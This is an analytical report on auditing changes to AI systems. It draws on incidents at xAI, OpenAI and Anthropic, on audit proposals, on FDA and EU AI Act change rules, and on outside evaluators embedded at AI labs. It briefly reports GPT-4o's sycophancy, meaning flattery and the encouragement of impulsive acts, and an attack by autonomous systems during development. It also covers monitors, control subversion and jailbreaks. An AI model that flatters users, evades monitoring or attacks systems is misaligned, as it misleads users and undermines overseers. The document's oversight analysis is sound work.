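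### What went wrong at xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic

Nobody has published a count of how often changes to AI systems fail. The known cases are those that users noticed, and most of the detail comes from the companies responsible. The cases differ in whether a better approval process would have helped:

| Incident | What changed | Kind of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Grok, February and May 2025 | System prompt | Someone bypassed the process |
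| GPT-4o, April 2025 | Weights | Staff followed the process, but the tests were inadequate |
| Claude, August and September 2025 | Servers and routing | The change was outside the model |
| Claude Code, March and April 2026 | Default setting, product code and system prompt | Staff followed the process, but the tests were inadequate; all three changes were outside the model |
| Claude Fable 5, June 2026 | Hidden limits on AI research | The company approved the limits but did not tell users |

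On May 14, 2025, someone changed the prompt of xAI's chatbot Grok on the social network X. Its answers then included theories about "white genocide" in South Africa, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025). In a statement reprinted by VentureBeat, xAI said the change was unauthorized and had bypassed its review process for prompts. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* describes an earlier case in February, when Grok briefly censored sources on how Elon Musk and Donald Trump spread misinformation. An xAI co-founder blamed that on an employee's unapproved change.

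An auditor who sampled approved prompt changes would have missed both changes, but comparing the production prompt with the last approved version would have caught them. In May xAI promised more checks, a monitoring team and public copies of Grok's prompts. Outsiders can review the public copies but can't verify that they match the prompts Grok is using.

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o too eager to please. The model flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update on April 28. OpenAI reported in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the update had gone through the usual evaluations, expert testing and a trial with a small number of users. Most results were good, but some experts said the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway because the trial users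 liked it.

OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy, the tendency of a model to tell users what they want to hear. OpenAI had also added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training signals, and people sometimes prefer an agreeable answer. A trial that measured what users liked could therefore favor the same sycophantic answers it was supposed to catch. An auditor who checked for completed tests and an approval would probably have found no deviation. It would have been more useful to read the testers' comments and ask how managers had resolved them.

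OpenAI expected the update's effects to be subtle and did not proactively announce it. The product kept the name GPT-4o, as it had through earlier updates. OpenAI has since added sycophancy tests to its release process and promised to treat behavior problems as grounds for stopping a release.

In April 2024, an Anthropic employee answered complaints about Claude's declining quality by explaining that every server loaded the same unchanging model file. The employee wrote, "We don't see anywhere where drift could happen" (quoted in Willison, 2024). Between August and early September 2025, however, three infrastructure faults made Claude's answers worse. Some requests went to the wrong servers, some answers contained odd characters or broken code, and the system sometimes chose poorer responses than it should have. The Decoder reports that Anthropic's internal checks did not catch the faults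 right away and that many user reports led the company to them.

The routing fault at first affected 0.8 percent of requests to Claude Sonnet 4, but 16 percent in the worst hour, according to a summary of Anthropic's report, *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025). About 30 percent of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one request sent to the wrong kind of server. As with Knight Capital's eighth server, a test could pass on one machine while customers used another. Sending more test requests is of limited help, because the routing tended to keep a user on the same server. If the manufacturer sent 200 test invoices in one session, all of them might reach the right kind of server.

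**Claude Code in 2026.** Three separate changes made Claude Code worse in March and April 2026, as described in Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*:

- On March 4 Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning, to make the tool faster. It told users and reversed the change on April 7 after they complained.
- On March 26 it released code meant to clear the model's old reasoning once, after an hour without activity. The code instead cleared it on every later turn, which made Claude forgetful until a repair on April 10.
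- On April 16 it added a line to the system prompt asking for shorter answers. Coding quality fell, and Anthropic removed the line on April 20.

The faulty code passed human and AI review, several kinds of automated tests, and use by Anthropic staff. It caused trouble only in sessions that had been idle, and two unrelated experiments hid the problem during testing. Many employees were also using a different version of the tool from the public one, so their use of it was weaker evidence of what customers would experience. When Anthropic later had two of its models review the faulty code along with the related code, Opus 4.7 found the bug but Opus 4.6 did not.

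Anthropic tested the prompt line for several weeks and saw no decline. After the complaints, it ran a broader set of evaluations, and one showed a 3 percent drop. Small drops are hard to detect. A developer would need to test each version on about 2,900 independent tasks to have an 80 percent chance of noticing a fall in the task completion rate from 80 to 77 percent. Fewer might be enough if both versions did the same tasks. Anthropic now runs a broad set of evaluations for every change to Claude Code's system prompt.

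Customers found their own evidence in this case. InfoQ (2026) reports that Stella Laurenzo analyzed 6,852 Claude Code session files and found that the model had begun to edit code sooner, after less research and reasoning. These symptoms largely matched Anthropic's explanation. She could do this analysis because the tool kept detailed records of its actions, and a company that kept only final answers would have had much less to compare.

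Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, with limits on its use for AI research, and did not tell users when these limits altered the model's behavior. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that the company reversed the policy after researchers and developers accused it of "secret sabotage." By June 11 it had replaced the hidden changes with a filter like those it used for other safety risks, according to Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*.

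The limits were present from launch, not added in an update, but a company could introduce similar ones later in the same way. An auditor of the change process would check for authorization, testing and approval, and might find all three in order. Users who measured the model's research ability would still have been misled, because the company deliberately made the change and hid it from them.

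## Whether auditing the update process can replace auditing each model version

Benchmarking could let an auditor reuse an old evaluation of an AI model that hasn't changed. An auditor who trusted a newly trained model because the developer had trained, tested and approved it carefully would be relying on process evidence more heavily than financial auditors do. Financial auditors test the three-way match again after someone rewrites it.

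### The benchmarking premises applied to a model

The table below applies the three premises of benchmarking to the match and to an AI model, along with the PCAOB's preference for a control that the auditor can trace to a defined program.

| Condition | Three-way match | AI model with the same weights | Newly trained AI model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully automated | Yes | Yes, but the same input can get different answers | Yes, with the same problem |
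| Effective general controls | The auditor can test them | An auditor with inside access can test them | An auditor with inside access can test them |
| Unchanged since the baseline | Compilation dates and settings can show this | Hashes show it for the weights, but not for prompts, filters or tools | No |
| Traceable to a defined program | Usually | Matters little if nothing has changed | No |

Most AI systems generate text partly at random, so a model that reads an invoice correctly once may misread it the next time. Abraham and Bucknall note that customers can reduce this variation with certain settings but may not be able to keep the same version running. The baseline for a model must therefore be a success rate over many trials, and that rate may reveal little about rare failures. If a model gives dangerous advice in 1 of every 10,000 conversations, an evaluation of 1,000 conversations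 has only about a 10 percent chance of including a case. Over a million conversations a day, the model would give such advice about 100 times.

The premise about general controls applies best to AI models. A developer can limit who edits the weights and prompts, log every edit, and stop people from releasing their own changes. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) observe in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* that IT auditors' skills and frameworks such as COBIT transfer well to these controls.

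To show that nothing has changed, the developer needs hashes of the weights and a record of the prompt, filters, tools, routing and numerical precision in use on each date.

Even if all of these stay the same, a safety test can go out of date because users find new jailbreaks, which are ways of wording a request to get around a model's safeguards. The match can also stop working when suppliers begin to issue credits, but credits are rare, while many people are looking for jailbreaks.

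A newly trained model is a changed control, and an auditor can learn little about the effects of the change from the record of it. The manufacturer's auditor could see that release 14 rewrote the match and that the other 25 releases of the year did not touch it. Training, however, can adjust numbers throughout the weights, and nobody can reliably identify which ones the model uses to read invoice totals or to refuse to help build a weapon. A developer might train a model further only to improve its coding, but an auditor couldn't tell from the training records whether this had also changed how the model handles invoices.

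The auditor therefore has to judge the new model by its behavior, and tests cover only part of that behavior. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) explains that the risk methods used in the nuclear and aerospace industries assume people can specify most failures in advance. This is a poor assumption for systems that accept almost any request and whose reasoning is opaque.

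### The case for auditing the process

Outsiders can't test every change in time. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major AI models come out roughly every 110 days. A team that needed six weeks per model could test each one, but not also every change to prompts, filters and routing between releases.

Developers don't always allow six weeks, either. TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test* reports that METR had less time to test OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini than it had for earlier models. METR also said that testing capabilities before release is not enough by itself to manage the risks.

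Another argument is that outsiders often can't tell which version their results apply to. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing*, the company has supported independent evaluations of early checkpoints since GPT-4. A checkpoint is a copy of a model saved during training, and the developer may train the model further before releasing it. An auditor inside the company can check things that outsiders can't learn by sending the model test questions. The auditor can compare the hash of the evaluated weights with the hash on the servers that customers use. The auditor can also start from the production log and look for versions that were released without a required evaluation, or that failed one but were released because a manager overruled the result.

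Some harm can also happen before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of the final checkpoint could not have caught problems like the "Hugging Face incident," an attack by OpenAI's autonomous systems, because it arose much earlier in development. Apollo adds that many risks depend on the procedures around a model, such as whether the company's monitors cover every internal use. Apollo was seeking a role as an inside evaluator when it wrote this, but its point about timing holds regardless, because even a perfect test at release cannot prevent damage that a model caused during training.

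### The case against relying on it alone

Staff can follow a process and still release a harmful model, as OpenAI's did with the sycophantic GPT-4o update.

Gomez and colleagues cite Equifax, an American credit bureau that suffered a large data breach in 2017. Equifax had risk registers and policies for handling incidents, but it left known vulnerabilities unpatched. The case is a good argument against audits limited to reading policies and interviewing managers. It is a weaker argument against process audits in general than the GPT-4o case, because an auditor who sampled the vulnerabilities and checked whether they had been patched might well have found the failure.

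New capabilities are a harder problem. The manufacturer's auditor knows what the match is supposed to do with every kind of invoice, but an AI developer chooses evaluations based largely on what earlier models could do and what its staff can imagine. If a new model can do something nobody thought to test, the process can work exactly as designed and still miss it. The developer will probably use similar evaluations for the next several models, so one gap can affect all of them.

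Process evidence also can't settle difficult judgments. In August 2026 Anthropic published a report on the risks of its models, including the risk from AI that speeds up AI research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low. But METR, which had seen extensive private data, considered it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. An auditor checking whether Anthropic had completed its risk report would have found that it had, but METR had to examine evidence about the models themselves to question the report's conclusion.

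Financial auditing doesn't allow complete substitution either, since the PCAOB always requires some direct checking of the accounts. Someone auditing an AI model who relied only on the update process would apply a weaker standard than auditors apply to the manufacturer's invoices, even though an AI failure could do far more damage than a wrong payment.

Process audits can still prevent a lot of duplicated work. If an inside auditor confirms that the developer ran sound evaluations on the released version, outsiders don't need to repeat all of them, but someone has to run them on each newly trained model.

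### What researchers propose

In *Auditing Large Language Models* (2023), Jakob Mökander and colleagues proposed three layers of audit. Governance audits examine the developer's organization and procedures. Model audits examine a model's capabilities and limits after its initial training but before release. Application audits examine products built on the model, including their effects over time. The results of each layer inform the others. For example, a governance audit might identify a capability the developer has not tested, which a model audit could then test.

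In the manufacturer's case, a governance audit would cover the AI developer's release rules, a model audit would test the new weights, and an application audit would check how well the finished system reads invoices. A governance audit that found no problems would not show that the system can read an invoice in Portuguese.

Gomez and colleagues use similar levels for internal audit, which a company's own auditors carry out for its board. They group access, logging and monitoring controls into a system level, and they rate how quickly findings at each level go out of date:

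| Level | What auditors examine | How quickly findings lose value |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Dangerous capabilities, reliability of filters | Fast |
| System | Access controls, logging, monitoring, response to incidents | At a medium rate |
| Governance | Who makes decisions, board oversight, release rules | Slowly |

They suggest annual audits for governance and stable systems, and more frequent audits for selected high-risk areas, especially models and the fastest-changing systems. The ratings are their own judgments, and they give no measurements of how often old findings turn out to be wrong. Governance can also change fast at AI companies. OpenAI published guidelines on safety documentation for training runs in September 2026 and a staged scheme for managing risk in November, so an audit of its release process in August would have missed important parts of the current process.

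*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), the most detailed proposal for outside audits, suggests matching the timing of each check to how fast its subject changes. Auditors would review governance, safety culture and release rules in depth once or twice a year. A training run, release or incident could trigger its own review. Software would continuously monitor fast-changing elements such as settings and API behavior.

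Under their plan, a certificate would list the conditions it depends on, such as the model version, safety settings and means of access. If a condition changed materially, the certificate would lapse or drop to a lower level until someone reviewed the change. This is close to benchmarking, but the conditions would be public and the certificate would expire automatically.

It is difficult to decide which changes are material enough to suspend a certificate. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that AI has no agreed equivalent of the materiality threshold in financial auditing. If every prompt edit suspended the certificate, it would hardly ever be valid. But a developer could remove a filter and keep the certificate if only new weights suspended it.

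Abraham and Bucknall suggest that different changes should trigger different requirements. A large shift in capabilities or refusals, or a new dangerous capability, would require a full re-evaluation. A measurable drift in answers to a fixed set of prompts would require updated documentation. Any change to a component such as the system prompt or a filter would require disclosure within a set time. They describe their numerical thresholds as illustrative, and warn that developers could tune a system to keep its answers to the fixed prompts steady while its other behavior changes. Their capability trigger depends on testing the changed model, so it can't justify skipping that test.

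None of these proposals would replace tests of the model with governance audits. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to look beyond individual models to the whole organization, but also to check that the evaluations are sound.

### Rules that approve changes in advance

Medical regulators have had a similar problem with software that improves through retraining. Since December 2022, American law has explicitly let the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approve a "predetermined change control plan" along with a device. A manufacturer that follows an approved plan doesn't need a new FDA review for each change. The FDA's final guidance for AI-enabled devices, first issued in December 2024, asks for a description of the planned changes, a protocol for developing, testing and releasing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. *Update Opacity* (Ferrario and Hatherley, 2026) describes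 an earlier FDA framework that also paired a list of expected changes with a protocol for making them.

Suppose a company sells software that looks for tumors in lung scans. Its plan allows the company to retrain the software on scans from more hospitals, provided the new version still finds at least 92 percent of the tumors in a protected set of test scans. The FDA doesn't review each new version, but the company has to test each one. If a version finds only 90 percent, the company can't release it under the plan.

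The plan therefore replaces the regulator's repeated review but not the testing of each version. It works well for this software because the job is narrow and doctors can establish the right answers. A general-purpose developer would have trouble writing such a plan for a new model, because it can't list everything the model might learn to do. It could more easily write one for a narrow change, such as an update to a filter.

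The EU AI Act has a similar rule for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring. Before selling such a system, the provider must show in a "conformity assessment" that it meets the Act's requirements. According to Ferrario and Hatherley, a later change is a "substantial modification" and requires a new assessment if it was not foreseen in the original assessment and either affects compliance or changes the system's intended purpose. Under Article 43, changes to a system that keeps learning after release are not substantial modifications if the provider planned and documented them in the original assessment.

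The Act also requires a quality management system, including procedures for managing modifications. For some high-risk systems, an outside body assesses this management system and then audits it periodically. The same body examines the AI system's technical documentation and can test the system itself, so the EU doesn't treat a good management system as sufficient. Providers of many other high-risk systems do the assessment themselves. After a postponement in July 2026, the duties for high-risk systems begin on December 2, 2027 or August 2, 2028, depending on the type of system.

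Ferrario and Hatherley point out that a permitted change can still mislead people who have learned when to trust the old version. Suppose the manufacturer's clerks know that the AI model often confuses 1 and 7 on faxed invoices, so they check those digits. An approved update fixes this but makes the model worse at reading handwritten corrections. The model's overall accuracy is the same, but the clerks are still checking 1s and 7s instead of handwritten corrections. The developer therefore needs to tell customers about some changes even if they don't require a new assessment.

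Developers of general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, have separate duties under the Act and a voluntary code of practice from 2025. Developers of the riskiest models write a report explaining why they consider the risks acceptable. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, OpenAI considers at least every six months whether to update the reports on its most capable models, and it must revise a report if further training changes a model's capabilities or a new integration increases the risk.

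The code also lets developers reuse some evidence from earlier models. A developer can do less for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than one it has already assessed, for example by not commissioning some outside evaluations. The new model still needs some testing, because it qualifies only if it scores no worse than the old one on quick tests for the risk concerned and the developer knows of no difference between them that would be expected to increase the risk.

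Rules for changes outside the weights are less developed. The European Commission's guidelines set a threshold for substantial modification based on the computing power used, but Abraham and Bucknall note that it mainly concerns fine-tuning and doesn't address many changes to a deployed system. Under the code, developers should assign responsibility for assuring the board that their risk management is adequate. Gomez and colleagues explain that the developer can choose who does this work, so the code doesn't guarantee an outside audit of the update process.

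### Assessors inside OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes safeguards for each stage of a model's life. A model has to pass one review before staff can use it outside research and another before release to customers. Frontier models are trained without live internet access, and a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. An auditor could test the halt directly by ordering one and timing it. The reviews are harder to test, because the auditor has to judge whether the reviewers had the right evidence as well as whether they met.

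The written evidence is also still developing. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* says the company wants structured safety documentation before it continues any frontier reinforcement learning run. The paper treats a full safety case, a complete argument from evidence that the risks are acceptable, as an aspiration for now, so an auditor can't yet hold OpenAI to a settled format.

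OpenAI and Anthropic have begun to let outside assessors work in their offices:

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announced | October 15, 2026 | November 16, 2026 | November 13, 2026 |
| Team and length | Six people | Six people for four months | Six weeks, from early December |
| Subject | Risks from Anthropic's models | Whether models try to subvert the company's control, and whether it would notice | How well OpenAI's alignment evaluations capture behavior such as deception |
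| Access | "Employee-like" | Limited to the agreed subjects | A handful of models and selected evaluations |
| Limits on publication | Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto a report | OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information | OpenAI can request redactions, and results on internal-only models stay private |

The information on METR comes from Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) and EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and fewer rights to publish than METR. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describe the other two arrangements.

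METR's access to Anthropic's data and its disclosure rights have improved quickly. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, by three METR staff (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), relied entirely on Anthropic's internal risk report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review, but it made no redactions. For its November review, METR saw extensive private data and had the right to disclose whether Anthropic's redactions affected its findings.

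However, in a companion assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, METR said that the company had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. Readers know that this evidence exists and what METR concluded from it, but they can't check the reasoning. Customers who read a service auditor's report are in a similar position, although they usually get a list of the tests.

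METR and Goodfire are also working at OpenAI. OpenAI says METR will look for misaligned behavior in its largest reinforcement learning run so far, and Goodfire will study how models work internally, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers make them safer (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*). Mowshowitz welcomes the program but says it falls short of the access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September.

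Transluce acknowledges that its access is not comparable to an employee's. It can ask for more access, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI declined, and will send its unredacted findings to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. It takes no payment for the pilot, which removes one of the conflicts of interest that service auditors have.

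The limits on talking to staff could matter a great deal, because auditors often learn how a process works in practice by asking the people who carry it out. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with any employee not on an approved list. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. Sydney Von Arx of the research group Nightingale told NPR that none of the assessors can read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen these relationships.

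Most of this work examines how models behave and whether the company's tests and monitors would catch bad behavior. In audit terms, it is closest to testing the design of a control. A change control audit would also take a sample from a complete list of the year's releases and check for evidence that each sampled version passed the required evaluations before release. No announcement describes such a test as the main purpose of an assessment, though METR's access at Anthropic might allow one.

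METR's earlier *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed AI companies rather than individual models, on a schedule that didn't depend on releases. The companies supplied their most capable internal models and private information about how they used and monitored AI. The assessment resembles the periodic reviews that Brundage and colleagues recommend, but the public version is weaker evidence because the companies approved what METR could disclose.

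### Three changes in one month

Suppose the developer of the manufacturer's invoice model makes three changes in March. On March 4 it updates the address of its help page in the system prompt. On March 12 it loosens a filter against hacking requests because it has been blocking ordinary programming questions. On March 25 it replaces the model with a newly trained one. An auditor working inside the company has already found its general controls effective.

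| Change | What the auditor can learn from the records | What someone still has to test | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt edit | A second person approved it, the live prompt matches the approved text, and nothing else changed | Nothing beyond the developer's standard checks | Process evidence |
| Filter update | The tested filter is the one now running | Harmful requests it should block and ordinary ones it should allow | A targeted re-test |
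| New model | The required evaluations covered the released weights, and nobody overruled a failure | Capabilities, safety and the main uses | A full evaluation |

Process evidence is enough for the prompt edit because a new help address is very unlikely to affect how the model reads an invoice or answers a dangerous question. Whether an edit needs testing depends on its content. Anthropic's one-line request for shorter answers made Claude Code worse at programming, so an edit like that needs a targeted re-test. Staff have an incentive to call every edit minor because minor edits need less work, so the auditor should read a sample of the edits that skipped testing, or all of them if there are only a few hundred.

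Suppose the developer claims that the updated filter still blocks at least 99 percent of hacking requests of a certain kind. The auditor could send it 299 new requests of that kind. If the filter blocks them all, the 95 percent upper confidence limit on its miss rate is 1 percent. That limit applies only to requests like the ones in the test, and real attackers will look for exceptions, so skilled testers should also try to get around the filter. Because the model's weights are the same, the developer needs to repeat only the evaluations that ran with the old filter in place.

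The new model needs a full evaluation, but the auditor doesn't have to run all of it. The auditor can check that the hashes match, read the testers' comments, rerun some of the developer's evaluations and add a few that the developer has never seen. The manufacturer should still run its 200 old invoices through the new model, because the developer may not have tested invoices.

The order of the changes can create another gap. Suppose the developer finished evaluating the new model on March 10, using the old filter. By March 25 each change has its own approval and test results, but nobody has tested the new model with the new filter. The new model may be better at hacking, which would make every request the filter misses more dangerous. To prevent untested combinations from being released, the release tool should record the exact weights, prompt, filter and tools, and block the release until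 they have passed the safety tests together.

This check has to work without the auditor's help. Gomez and colleagues estimate that even a rapid, limited audit review takes six to eight weeks. A review that began on March 4 would therefore end in the second half of April at the earliest, after customers had used the new model for about three weeks.
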